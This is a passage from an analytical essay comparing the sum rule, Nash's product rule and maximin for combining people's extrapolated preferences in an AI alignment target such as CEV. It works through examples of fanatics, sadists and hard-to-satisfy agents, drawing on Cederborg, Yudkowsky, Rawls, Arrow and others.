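Multiplying the linear agent's utility by a million would not change these figures. The linear agent gets more because of the shape of its utility function, which doesn't depend on the choice of units.

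The nine other agents lose little, even though one agent out of ten gets 53 percent of the resources, which looks like a utility monster's share. Their loss of 6.2 percent means that each would be indifferent between the 0.053 they get and a gamble with a 93.8 percent chance of an equal share and a 6.2 percent chance of nothing. With nine others, their loss never exceeds 7 percent, whatever the value of a. The case is clearer still if people can be completely satisfied. If the utility of each of the nine rises linearly until they have 0.05 of the resources and then stays flat, each gets the full 0.05, and the linear agent takes the remaining 0.55 without making anyone else worse off.

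The nine get nothing in exchange for the resources they give up, so it would be misleading to call this a trade. If the rule had counted gains from an equal starting share, it would have allowed no transfer to the linear agent. A real trade might involve risk. A person whose a is 0.5 would value a coin toss between 0.2 and nothing the same as 0.05 for certain. The linear agent would give as much as 0.1 for the same coin toss, so both could gain by exchanging it for an amount between 0.05 and 0.1.

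The size of the population also matters. A linear agent always gets 1/a times as much as each of the others, or ten times as much if a is 0.1. In a world of eight billion, that is still a tiny fraction of the total. Linear agents would have to make up about 9 percent of the population to take half of everything. If nearly everyone were linear, the few easily satisfied people would lose more than 7 percent compared with an equal division, but never more than about 31 percent.

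The linear agent is therefore not much like Nozick's utility monster, because other people lose so little utility when it gains. The remaining objection is about its share of resources. Someone who believes that people are entitled to equal shares, however they would use them, will still think the linear agent gets too much.

### Risk aversion and bargaining

Bargaining theorists have known a version of this result since Alvin Roth's 1979 work. In 1981 Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that under Nash's solution a more risk-averse person gets a worse deal. Risk aversion is closely connected to satiation because both come from the same curve. A person whose a is 0.1 would regard a thousandth of the resources for certain as about as good as a coin toss between all of them and none. Someone so reluctant to gamble can make only a weak threat to walk away when the alternative to a deal is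 nothing.

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, identify the relevant quantity as the elasticity of utility, the percentage by which a person's utility rises when their share rises by 1 percent. The elasticity is a for yᵃ and 1 for linear utility, which is why the linear agent's share was 1/a times as large as anyone else's.

They also show that the 1981 result, which holds when one person is more averse than another to every possible risk, can fail if there are a few exceptions. A person who is more averse to nearly all risks can still get a better deal against every opponent, if the exceptions are risks of a breakdown or of something about as bad. So under the product rule, people lose out by being especially afraid of ending up with almost nothing. A general taste for safety doesn't have to hurt them much.

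Risk aversion can even help a person when some agreements are gambles that might leave them worse off than no agreement. Roth and Rothblum (1982) explain in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that a more risk-averse person then needs better terms to accept. They also note that risk aversion is a disadvantage when people are dividing goods or other riskless outcomes. The examples here don't allow for the benefit, because nobody can fall below a baseline of 0.

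### Utility without a ceiling

In the collector example from the previous section, the kth project on the AI's endless list has an expected yield of 1.5ᵏ stars and uses up everything the other nine want. If the AI carries it out with probability p, and otherwise gives the nine their future, the product is p × 1.5ᵏ × (1 − p)⁹. This is largest at p = 0.1 for every project on the list, so the nine keep a 90 percent chance of getting what they want, compared with no chance under the sum rule.

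But the AI still has no best option, because each project gives a product 50 percent larger than the project before it. This is probability fanaticism again, although it now mostly affects how the collector's own tenth is spent.

The single gamble with an infinite expected number of stars is a bigger problem for the product rule, because scale invariance protects people from large utilities but not from infinite ones. If the AI takes that gamble with probability p, the product is infinite for every p above 0 and below 1. The rule therefore ranks a 1 percent chance that the nine lose everything the same as a 99 percent chance.

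### Which compromise people prefer

Philosophers usually test these rules against their own intuitions about a few striking cases. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) instead generated many simple cases by computer and asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" in each.

Participants imagined that a local health department wanted their views on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. Depending on the version, the proposals cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a medical visit, or added years of life. In one case, the first proposal saved the three groups $51, $1 and $1 per visit, the second saved them $1, $101 and $101, and the third saved each group $51. The sum rule selects the second proposal, with a total of $203 against $153 for the third. The product rule selects the third, with a product of 132,651 against 10,201 for the second.

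Each of the four conditions had 102 participants, and the conditions differed in the charts shown with the numbers. Each condition produced 216 answers to cases in which the sum and product rules disagree. Without charts, 54 percent of these answers matched the product rule, 17 percent matched the sum rule, and 29 percent matched neither. With charts, between 67 and 76 percent matched the product rule. The highest figure came from a bar chart on which the sum rule's choice covers the largest area, so the charts probably did not create the preference for the product rule by visually favoring its choice.

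The answers given without charts are weaker evidence. When both rules supported the same proposal, people without charts chose it only 42 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. With charts, people chose it 64 to 76 percent of the time, which suggests that many people found the numbers alone hard to follow.

People might prefer the product rule simply because they dislike inequality. Moore and colleagues tested this by comparing it with a version of the sum rule that subtracts a penalty for unequal results. Whenever the two rules disagreed, participants preferred the product rule's choice, however large the penalty. They also preferred the product rule's choice to maximin's. Moore and colleagues do not claim that anyone multiplied the numbers in their head, and they note that people in other countries might answer differently.

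The experiment supports the product rule as a way of dividing ordinary benefits among ordinary groups, but it provides much less evidence about fanatics. All three groups' benefits were in the same units, such as dollars or days, so participants never had to decide whether to ignore a difference in intensity. No group had a stake thousands of times larger than another's, or an appetite that the others lacked. Asking for the best "compromise" may also have encouraged participants to look for something every group could accept, whereas asking for the best outcome might not have.

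### Fanatical moral theories

A similar problem arises within one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. A common proposal is to add up how good each option is according to each theory, weighted by the theory's probability. This is a form of the sum rule, and it is also vulnerable to fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. But there are about 10¹⁹ insects, more than a billion times the number of humans, so even a very small chance that they suffer leads her to devote nearly all her time and money to them.

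Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead model the decision as bargaining between the theories. They multiply the theories' gains after raising each gain to the power of the theory's probability, so a more likely theory has more influence. If there are only two options and the baseline is each theory's worst available result, the option preferred by a theory with a 1 percent probability is chosen 1 percent of the time, however many insects there are. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this resistance to fanaticism as an advantage of bargaining. They argue that a settlement must be acceptable under every theory, so an option that has value under only one unlikely theory is a poor candidate.

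Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a weighted sum that first puts the theories on a common scale over the product rule, partly because the product rule treats a gamble between extremes like a real compromise, and partly because its results depend on how we group decisions. They say fanaticism is the most plausible reason to disagree with them. But they are not sure that fanaticism is always a mistake, and they show that the product rule does not completely prevent it.

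The exception depends on the baseline. Suppose a common-sense theory has a 99 percent probability and a fanatical one has 1 percent. Each assigns 1 to its own favorite option and 0 to the other's. If the baseline is 0 for both, the fanatical option gets a 1 percent chance. If the baseline stays at 0 for the fanatical theory but falls to −49 for the common-sense theory, on which a failure to agree would be a disaster, that chance rises to 50 percent. At −99 it reaches 100 percent, so the disaster is avoided but the common-sense option has no chance of being chosen, even though the theory favoring it is almost certainly true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases meet this condition, partly because moral theories do not literally bargain, so it is not obvious what would happen if they failed to agree.

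## The baseline of the product rule and agents who want others harmed

The product rule measures gains from a baseline, which has mostly been zero for everybody so far. Moore and colleagues note that it could also be an extreme value or the result of some default strategy. They don't regard the choice as a significant assumption, since we can stipulate it. This is reasonable when the options are three ways of making medical visits cheaper, but when some people want others to suffer, the baseline can determine whether anyone suffers.

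### The spectators under three baselines

In the second example, the victim's utility is 1 − 500t and each of a million spectators has 1 + 0.001t, where t is the amount of harm. Suppose the baseline is a world in which nobody exists, worth 0 to everyone. The product is then (1 − 500t) × (1 + 0.001t)ᴺ, where N is a million. As t rises, the spectators' gains grow at a combined proportional rate of about 1,000, while the victim's gain shrinks at a proportional rate of 500/(1 − 500t). The product is largest where these rates are equal, which happens when t is about 0.001 and the victim's utility is about 0.5.

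So the victim loses half of what makes life better than not existing, and each spectator gains a millionth of a unit. This is much better for the victim than the −499 that the sum rule selects, and the victim can never fall below 0. But a larger crowd leaves the victim closer to 0. With ten million spectators the victim keeps 0.05, and with a billion, 0.0005. With half a million spectators or fewer, the product rule selects no harm. The sum rule has the same threshold, because when everyone starts with a gain of exactly 1, a small proportional change is the same size as an absolute one.

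Now suppose the baseline is everyone's unharmed life, which is worth 1 to each person. Any harm would leave the victim below the baseline, and the rule doesn't allow that, so t is 0 however many spectators there are.

A third possible baseline is rule by a randomly chosen person. The victim would choose no harm and every spectator would choose the maximum, so the expected value of t is 1,000,000/1,000,001, or about 0.999999. Less harm would leave the spectators worse off than under the lottery, and more would leave the victim worse off. The product rule must therefore select that value, which puts the victim's utility within 0.001 of −499.

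This last baseline has some appeal, though it may look perverse. It treats everyone alike, and nobody has to decide what a normal life is worth. Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, studied a version for two people. If they can't agree, one of them, picked at random, chooses the bargain, "subject to a reasonable restriction". The spectator example has no such restriction.

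### A parliament with a lottery

The lottery came into discussions of CEV from the moral parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006 for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Newberry and Ord (2021) formalized the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. The delegates trade votes, propose compromises and then vote. Newberry and Ord favor a system in which an option with 30 percent of the votes has a 30 percent chance of winning. This gives a majority a reason to bargain with a minority, since the minority's votes always carry some chance of success.

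Arbital uses this parliament to explain how a small group could protect animals under CEV, since delegates can use most of their limited influence on the few decisions they care about most. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, describes what might happen if the delegates represented billions of extrapolated people. They vote once, on which successor AI to build, and must negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote, although it won't.

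Cederborg assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly. He also assumes that a tiny number of people believe everyone else is a heretic and want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. He calls these people fanatics, but in the terms used here they are sadists.

Without a deal, the sadists' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment. The heretics' delegates believe those votes have some chance of winning, and they can remove that chance only by persuading the sadists' delegates to vote for something else. If the heretics' delegates prefer a large chance of a lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum, they offer to vote for the lesser punishment of the heretics in return for the sadists' delegates doing the same. The sadists' delegates accept because they also prefer the large chance of the lesser punishment. Nearly everyone then votes for it, and the AI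 carries it out.

The lesser punishment can be severe, as long as it is much better than the worst thing a very capable AI could think of. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and tortures them for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

The two sides can make this deal only because they compare the punishments differently. If the sadists are 1 percent of the population, they must think the lesser punishment is at least a hundredth as good as the maximum, while the heretics must think the maximum is more than a hundred times as bad as the lesser. This seems possible, because a sadist might be nearly satisfied once the heretics are in agony, while the heretics would still care a great deal about how much worse it could get.

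A later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg 2025), concludes more generally that the parliament gives people more power the more harm they want to do. If Bill thinks everyone else deserves to suffer, the other delegates will give him only something minor to prevent minor harm, but much more to prevent terrible harm.

Cederborg also suggests that this was easy to miss because a lottery seems safe for one undecided person. It would be surprising if one of the moral theories that person took seriously called for harming another. But among billions of people, some will certainly want to hurt others, so the same lottery may be very dangerous for a whole population.

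### What one percent can demand

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in the note he added to Arbital in 2023. He writes that the danger arises if most people's utilities have "negative skew", meaning that an enemy can hurt them much more with a given amount of resources than a friend could help them. In his example, 1 percent of the population would prefer to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared to nothing. He concludes that these people could "steal the entire future" if the baseline is a random dictator.

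We can check this by calculating what the lottery is worth to everyone else. Let Heaven be worth 1, nothing 0 and Hell −H, and let sadists make up a share q of the population. If all the others agree on Heaven, the lottery's expected value to each of them is (1 − q) − qH, or 1 − q(1 + H). They would therefore give up as much as q(1 + H) of Heaven's value to avoid the lottery. With Yudkowsky's numbers, q(1 + H) is 0.01 × 101, or 1.01, slightly more than Heaven's entire value. The lottery is worth −0.01 to them, so they would rather have nothing.

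If the sadists are 1 percent of the population, an H of 99 is enough to make the others willing to give up everything. If the sadists are one in a million, H has to be about a million. A higher H can lead to outcomes much worse than nothing, like Cederborg's lesser punishment. With 1 percent sadists and an H of 10,000, the lottery is worth about −99 to everyone else, so they would accept a guaranteed outcome 99 times as bad as Heaven is good.

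The product rule doesn't depend on the units of each person's utility, but this doesn't help here because H compares three outcomes on one person's own scale. An H of 100 means the person would be indifferent between nothing and a gamble with a 1 in 101 chance of Hell and a 100 in 101 chance of Heaven.

Yudkowsky agrees with Cederborg that this is more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that ordinary humans probably shouldn't have tried anyway.

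### From the parliament to the product rule

Cederborg and Yudkowsky both write about a parliament, and neither says that the product rule would give the same result. That is an inference, though a fairly natural one, since Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also set voting aside when they applied Nash's solution to moral theories. The inference holds completely for some sadists and only partly for others.

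Other people would give up at most q(1 + H). They might not have to give up that much, just as someone willing to pay $100 for a ticket might get it for $5. They need to give up the full amount only if the sadists won't accept less, and that depends on the sadists' own baseline.

Suppose the spoilants' utility is exactly the opposite of everyone else's, so that Hell is worth 100 to them and Heaven −1. With a 1 percent chance of getting their way, each spoilant expects 0.01 × 100 − 0.99, or 0.01, from the lottery, which is better for them than nothing and much better than Heaven. Everyone else expects −0.01. The product rule excludes anything better for the others because it would leave the spoilants below their baseline. The others therefore stay at −0.01 and, as Yudkowsky says, the whole future is lost. The lottery baseline left no choice under the product rule in the spectator example because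 the spectators were also exact opponents of the victim.

Many sadists would presumably want other things too. Suppose that each sadist gets 1 from Hell, 0 from Heaven, and v from having all the world's resources for harmless projects of their own, with smaller shares worth proportionally less. A sadist expects q from the lottery, so the sadists will accept a share of q/v or more. The product rule averages the least they would accept and the most the others would give, weighting each by the other side's or their own numbers as follows: (1 − q) × q/v + q × q(1 + H). With 1 percent sadists and an H of 100, this gives the following shares. (These figures are not in Yudkowsky's note.)

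| Value to a sadist of all resources for harmless use, with Hell worth 1 | Least the sadists would accept | Share the product rule gives them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| 0.1 | 10 percent | 10.9 percent |
| 0.02 | 50 percent | 50.5 percent |
| 0.0125 | 80 percent | 80.2 percent |

Sadists who would be just as happy with resources as with Hell get only 2 percent of the future, twice what they would get if they were harmless people with unusual projects. The sadists get nearly everything if they care about almost nothing except hurting people.

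They can also get more if Hell is worse. With v still at 1, an H of 1,000 gives them 11 percent, and an H of about 10,000 gives them everything. Cederborg's point about Bill therefore also applies to the product rule, though the rule gives sadists who have other interests much less than the maximum in Yudkowsky's note.

### Dropping the lottery

The obvious fix is to remove the lottery, so that in a parliament the option with the most support wins. Cederborg agrees that a tiny group of sadists could then no longer dominate, but he thinks the new problem would be just as serious. Suppose 51 percent of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. Hurting the minority would beat every alternative in a one-on-one vote, which would make it the Condorcet winner. Any AI that always chose the Condorcet winner would do it,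 even though the majority barely cares.

Narrow majorities don't usually behave like this in ordinary politics, partly because oppressing 49 percent of a country could start a civil war. People with only a weak desire to persecute a minority won't risk one. A sufficiently powerful AI could remove the risk and leave the majority with no reason to hold back. Cederborg notes that restoring the lottery would make the majority back down at once, but would also bring back the problem with small groups of sadists.

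The product rule avoids both of these problems because it doesn't count votes and can use a baseline without a lottery. Suppose there are 100 people, and t is the amount of harm. Each of the 51 in the majority has a utility of 1 + 0.01t, and each of the 49 in the minority has 1 − 100t. If the baseline is 0 for everybody, a little harm raises the majority's gains at a combined proportional rate of 0.51 and lowers the minority's at a rate of 4,900, so the product rule selects no harm, as does the sum rule. Either rule would allow harm only if each member of the majority gained at least 96 percent as much as each member of the minority lost.

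A mild wish held by a bare majority is dangerous mainly in systems that count votes. The spectators do better under the sum and product rules because they outnumber the victim by a million to one.

### Worst cases and empty worlds

If we reject the lottery, we need another baseline. Game theorists sometimes use the utility that each person can guarantee regardless of what everyone else does. With this baseline, nobody can end up worse off by taking part. But in a whole society, Alice's guarantee is what she would have if everyone else worked together to make her life as bad as possible.

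In the spectator example, the victim's worst available result is −499 and each spectator's is 1. If we use these as the baseline, the product is largest when t is 0.999999, the same as with the lottery. The spectators' baseline is the harmless world, so they gain nothing unless the victim suffers. Nakamura and Kaneko assume an outcome that is worst for everyone, but none exists here because the victim's best outcome is the spectators' worst.

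In a real society, the spectators could have terrible lives too if everyone turned on them. We can represent this by giving everyone the same low baseline.

| Everyone's baseline | Harm selected (t) | Victim's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| −9 | 0.01 | −4 |
| −99 | 0.1 | −49 |
| −999 | 1 | −499 |

The victim always keeps half the distance between the baseline and an unharmed life, but this gives little protection when the baseline is very low. Measured from a baseline of −999, even a loss of several units is a small proportional change, so the product rule behaves more and more like the sum rule as the baseline falls. Setting the baseline at the worst imaginable outcome for everybody therefore makes it easier to harm somebody.

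The empty world is a safer baseline for the victim, but it could let one person veto everyone else's survival. If one person in eight billion would prefer that nobody existed, any world with people in it would leave that person below the baseline, and the rule would have to select the empty world.

One proposal tries to avoid this by building the baseline from smaller groups. We leave out one person at a time, work out the best outcome for the people who remain, and set each person's baseline at the lowest utility they would have in any of these outcomes. The same procedure determines the outcomes for the smaller groups, down to a group of one, who gets what they want. Suppose n people want to live and another person wants as few people alive as possible. Each of the n then survives with probability n/(n + 1), so survival is almost certain for each of them in a population of billions.

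This takes away the veto, but it does less for the victim. Each person's baseline in the spectator example is 0, because nobody gets anything from a world that leaves them out. The result is the same as for the empty world, so the victim still loses half a unit. (Giving less weight to people's wishes about other people's lives might help, but this would change the preferences and not just the baseline.)

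### Changes that harm nobody

The victim did best when the baseline was everyone's unharmed life. This suggests letting the AI make only changes that leave nobody worse off, which economists call Pareto improvements. Cederborg discusses a version that keeps the lottery but allows delegates to vote only for such changes. The maximum punishment would no longer be an option, so sadists couldn't use it to extract concessions.

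Cederborg objects that no such changes exist for a large group, because whatever a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make things worse for someone. The delegates would then have no options to vote on, so he concludes that the proposal isn't coherent.

One reply uses an example to show that a change can harm nobody even when someone hates to see others do well. Nine heretics and one sadist can share twenty new cakes, and a machine can also torture the heretics. Each heretic's utility is the cake they get minus the torture they suffer. The sadist's utility is the sadist's own cake, plus the heretics' torture, minus the heretics' cake. If the sadist gets eleven cakes, each heretic gets one, and nobody is tortured, the sadist gains 11 − 9, or 2, and each heretic gains 1.

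The product rule also selects eleven cakes for the sadist and one for each heretic if the baseline is what everyone had before the new cakes. An ordinary person in the sadist's place would have got two cakes, the same as everyone else, so the sadist gets nine extra for resenting other people's. If the sadist minded each of the heretics' cakes nine times as much, the heretics would get a fifth of a cake each and the sadist 18.2. This baseline protects the victim in the spectator example, but the rule still rewards malice when there is something new to share.

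The reply also assumes that anyone who objects to an outcome would accept it if given enough of something else. Suppose Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that a future decided by an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a future without AI, however much cake he gets. Dave is a heretic who won't accept punishment in exchange for anything. If the baseline is a world without the AI, no use of the AI is acceptable to both of them. One such pair among eight billion people would be enough to rule out every use of the AI. This makes Cederborg's claim plausible for people as they are now, but whether it holds depends on what they would want after extrapolation.

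Cederborg's claim about doing nothing also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a world in which nobody built the AI, Bob might object to an idle one. But if the baseline is a world in which the AI exists and does nothing, then doing nothing can't make anyone worse off, and the AI always has that option. It would be a disappointing use of a superintelligence, but safer than the lottery. To get more out of the AI, its builders would have to overrule some objections. Cederborg's solution is to let people block hostile preferences about themselves, which changes the preferences that the rule combines.

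Suppose the harm is already happening and t is 0.5 today, so the victim has −249 and each spectator has 1.0005. If the baseline is people's present lives, the AI has to leave t at 0.5, because reducing the harm would leave every spectator slightly worse off and increasing it would hurt the victim. To protect the victim, the baseline has to be the life the victim would have had without the harm, and someone has to decide that the spectators have no claim to the enjoyment they would lose.

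## The maximin rule and the agents hardest to satisfy

The maximin rule gives the worst-off person's interests priority over everyone else's combined. This seems to protect someone in the victim's position, because a million spectators have no more influence than one. But some people are badly off because almost nothing satisfies them, and the rule gives their interests the same priority if they are the worst off.

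### The fanatic who gains least

In the first example, the fanatic's expected utility is pM and each of the nine others has 1 − p. The fanatic is worst off when p is low, and the others are worst off when p is high. The lowest utility is therefore greatest when pM = 1 − p, so p = 1/(1 + M).

| M | The fanatic's share (p) | Everyone's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
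| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 |

A fanatic with an M of a million takes everything under the sum rule. Under the maximin rule, it needs only a one-in-a-million chance of victory to be level with everyone else, so the nine others lose almost nothing. The dangerous agent under maximin is one with an M of 0.001, because it gains very little even from complete victory. To bring it level with the nine others, the AI gives it 99.9 percent of the future, and they keep a thousandth of what they wanted.

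Under the maximin rule, a person's share of the future doesn't depend on how many other people there are. One person with an ordinary stake who disagrees with eight billion others gets half the future, compared with about one part in eight billion under the product rule.

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, noticed that maximin can reverse the utilitarian preference for giving wealth to the people who get more satisfaction from it. Under maximin, someone who can't get much pleasure from anything may be the worst-off person, and so become the "touchstone of distribution policy" even though extra income does them little good.

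The maximin rule still depends on how we compare the fanatic's units of utility with other people's. One suggestion for the sum rule was to multiply a utility monster's utility by a very small number, but under maximin the same adjustment would turn a harmless agent into a monster.

An agent whose utility has no ceiling is much less of a problem under maximin. The AI would have a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5ᵏ) of carrying out the kth project on the collector's endless list, which yields 1.5ᵏ expected stars. For the twentieth project, that probability is about 0.0003. There is still no best project, but going further down the list makes almost no difference because the lowest utility can't exceed 1.

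Utility that can fall very low is more dangerous. If someone regards a certain outcome as worth −10 billion, even a one-in-a-million chance of it lowers their expected utility by 10,000. That probably makes them the worst-off person. The AI will then sacrifice other people's interests to reduce the chance slightly, until somebody else is equally badly off. If the person's utility has no lower bound, then for any probability above zero, some outcome is bad enough to have this effect.

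### Victims who are not the worst off

In the second example, the victim has 1 − 500t and each spectator has 1 + 0.001t. Any harm makes the victim the worst-off person, so maximin selects no harm, whatever the size of the crowd.

Now suppose that the spectators start at 0.2 instead of 1. They are then the worst off, and the only way to help them in this example is to harm the victim. The AI raises t until 1 − 500t = 0.2 + 0.001t, at t ≈ 0.0016. The victim loses about 0.8 and each spectator gains about 0.0000016. A single spectator at 0.2 would be enough to produce this result, and one at −500 would be enough to produce the maximum harm.

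A real AI could also help the spectators in ordinary ways, and it would have no reason to hurt the victim once the spectators were no longer the worst off. But until then, maximin requires the AI to use every available means of raising their utility, including hurting the victim, even when it can also help them in ordinary ways.

A single spoilant can do even more damage. Suppose everyone else has the same utility, h, which the AI can set anywhere from −100 (Hell) to 1 (Heaven), and the spoilant's utility is −h. Maximin selects h = 0, so eight billion people get a future no better than nothing. In Yudkowsky's lottery example, this took 1 percent of the population. If the spoilant is also miserable for other reasons and has a utility of −h − 10, maximin gives everyone −5.

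### People the AI can barely help

Suppose an eleventh person joins the first example, and this person's utility is −10 whatever the AI does. The lowest utility is then −10 for every value of p, so plain maximin ranks them all equally. It would rank an outcome just as highly if the other ten people were miserable, as long as none of them fell below −10.

Leximin, the usual way to settle ties, compares the next-lowest utilities. Here, the second-lowest utility belongs to the fanatic or to one of the nine, so p is again 1/(1 + M).

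Leximin helps only when the tie is exact. Suppose the eleventh person's utility is −10 + 0.001x, where x is their share of all resources, and everyone else's utility equals their own share. Both maximin and leximin then give the eleventh person everything, which raises them from −10 to −9.999 and leaves the other ten with 0. Exact ties would probably be rare for a powerful AI, since it could nearly always find some way to make a slight difference.

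Leximin follows from conditions that look fairly mild. Rawls (1982), in *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, mentions that Peter Hammond and Steven Strasnick independently proved a theorem to this effect in 1974. The important condition applies when a change affects only two people, one of whom is worse off than the other both before and after. The change is an improvement if the worse-off person gains, however much the other loses.

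This may seem acceptable for two people, but we can apply the rule repeatedly. Suppose a million people give up nearly everything, one after another, and each sacrifice raises the worst-off person's utility by a trillionth of a unit. Every step counts as an improvement, so the whole series does too, even though the worst-off person gains only a millionth of a unit in total.

In a more realistic case from Arrow, maximin seems to require medical procedures that might keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduced the rest of the population to poverty. Harsanyi (1975) objected more broadly that such a principle discriminates against the legitimate needs of anyone fortunate in any way, including people who are merely in reasonably good health.

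Rawls answered that such conflicts won't arise in practice, because the prospects of the better off and the worst off tend to rise together. Arrow thought this was clearly false, since a government can cut both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes. He added that if everyone's prospects did rise together, maximin and the sum rule would lead to the same policies. In his view, the real obstacle to complete income equality under maximin is that very high taxes discourage people from working. An AI that could produce everything without human labor would remove that obstacle.

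### Weaker priority for the worst off

We could give the worst off some priority without making it absolute. When all utilities are positive, we can choose a positive number a, replace each person's utility u with −1/uᵃ, and add up the results. A larger a gives more weight to people with low utilities. Arrow points out that as a goes to infinity, this rule approaches maximin. As a goes to 0, it approaches the product rule with a baseline of 0.

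For the fanatic example, the best p under these rules is as follows. (The calculations are not Arrow's.)

| a | M = 0.001 | M = 1 | M = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.45 | 0.000003 |
| no limit (maximin) | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.000001 |

The agent that gains least already gets 91 percent when a is 1. This agent stops dominating only when the priority is quite weak, and by then the rule is close to the product rule.

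Arrow interprets a as the caution of someone who might turn out to be any member of society. On this view, maximin suits a person with unlimited aversion to risk. But Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insists that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and he sets out to defend the fairness standard on separate grounds. So we can't dismiss his principle just because extreme caution is unreasonable.

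### Why Rawls didn't use utility

Korinek and Balwit call the rule that maximizes the lowest utility "Rawlsian", as is common in economics. Rawls did not apply maximin to utility, and in *Social Unity and Primary Goods* he calls the utility version a "serious misunderstanding" of his philosophy.

His principle applies to what he calls primary goods, which people need whatever else they want. They include basic liberties, free choice of occupation, positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Maximin applies to the remaining goods only once everyone has the same basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. The worst off are the people who can expect the fewest of these remaining goods over a whole life, so a rich person who is never satisfied doesn't count as one of them.

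Rawls gives two main reasons. Citizens of a free society have conflicting ideas of a good life, so they will never agree on how to compare people's success in life, but they can agree on who has more rights or income. He also thinks people can take responsibility for their aims. Society owes them a fair share of primary goods, and they should adjust their ambitions to what they can expect. "Strong feelings and zealous aspirations" do not entitle anyone to more, just as holding a conviction strongly is not evidence that it is true.

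This deals with the fanatic simply, because if p is a share of resources, maximin applied to resources gives each of the ten people a tenth, whatever M is. The basic liberties would also protect the victim, since spectators could not vote or trade those liberties away, however many spectators there were.

But maximin contributes little to this protection, most of which comes from measuring goods instead of utility. Arrow observes that utilitarians could do the same. If we assume that everyone gets the same satisfaction from a given income, and that each extra dollar adds less than the one before, the sum rule also divides a fixed amount equally. He also doubts that primary goods avoid the problem of comparing people. With several kinds of goods, we have to decide how much liberty or health is worth a given amount of income, and different people would trade them at different rates.

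Health is a particularly difficult case. Arrow's example is a person with haemophilia who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year, at 1973 prices, to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. An equal income would not make this person equally well off. Rawls sets special medical needs aside and assumes that everyone's abilities fall within a normal range. He admits that if his approach can't handle even ordinary illness, "the idea of primary goods may have to be abandoned".

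An AI that used primary goods would give people fair shares and let them pursue their own aims, rather than combine their extrapolated preferences. That may well be wiser. But dividing up resources doesn't settle disagreements about the single future everyone has to live in, such as whether humanity should remain biological.

### Expensive tastes

The argument about hard-to-please people continued as a debate over expensive tastes. Arrow had imagined one person who is content with water and soy flour and another who is desperate without fine old claret and plovers' eggs. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin adapted the example to describe Louis, who deliberately trains himself to need such luxuries to be as happy as other people. A society that equalized welfare would have to pay for them.

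Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agrees with Dworkin that society shouldn't pay for Louis's expensive tastes, but for a different reason. Dworkin thinks people should have equal resources, including some compensation for disabilities, and should bear the cost of their own tastes, except for cravings they wish they didn't have. Cohen thinks compensation should depend on whether people could have avoided their disadvantage, so Louis should pay for his tastes because he chose them.

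The two views differ over Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it, and who can't help hating fishing, which is cheap. Paul doesn't wish to be rid of his love of photography, so Dworkin's exception doesn't cover him. Cohen would subsidize his photography because he is unlucky that what he loves is expensive.

Cohen also describes a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterward, which an expensive medicine would prevent. The man lacks no ability, so the reason to give him the medicine must be that pain is bad for him. This seems right, and it counts against measuring only resources or primary goods. The immortal being in constant agony, whom Chappell used to defend the sum rule, could have the same income as everyone else and still have a much stronger claim.

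Dworkin and Cohen disagree about equality rather than maximin, but their disagreement applies to the agent with an M of 0.001. Dworkin's view suggests giving it an equal share. On Cohen's view, it might deserve more if its difficulty is a misfortune like chronic pain or depression, but not if it chose an aim that almost nothing can advance. Even if the difficulty is a misfortune, Cohen's view doesn't require giving the agent 99.9 percent of the future, because he doesn't claim that equality should override every other value.

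Extrapolation makes it harder to apply either view. People may adjust their tastes to the income they expect, as Rawls supposes, but they haven't yet chosen the preferences that extrapolation would give them. It is therefore unclear how far we can hold them responsible if those preferences are hard to satisfy.

### Comparing levels

The spectators have the same preferences in both versions of the spectator example. The only difference is that the second version subtracts 0.8 from their utility in every outcome. No choice they could make would reveal this constant, but it determines whether the AI hurts the victim.

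The constant matters just as much for the fanatic. If we add c to the fanatic's utility in every outcome, the best p becomes (1 − c)/(1 + M), restricted to values between 0 and 1. When M is 1, the fanatic gets nothing if c is 1 and everything if c is −1.

Even the fanatic with an M of a million is easy to satisfy, but only because we assumed that defeat leaves it at 0, the same as an ordinary person who gets nothing. If victory is instead worth 0 to the fanatic and defeat −1,000,000, it gains just as much from victory as before. But it is now worse off than everybody else unless its victory is certain, so maximin gives it the whole future.

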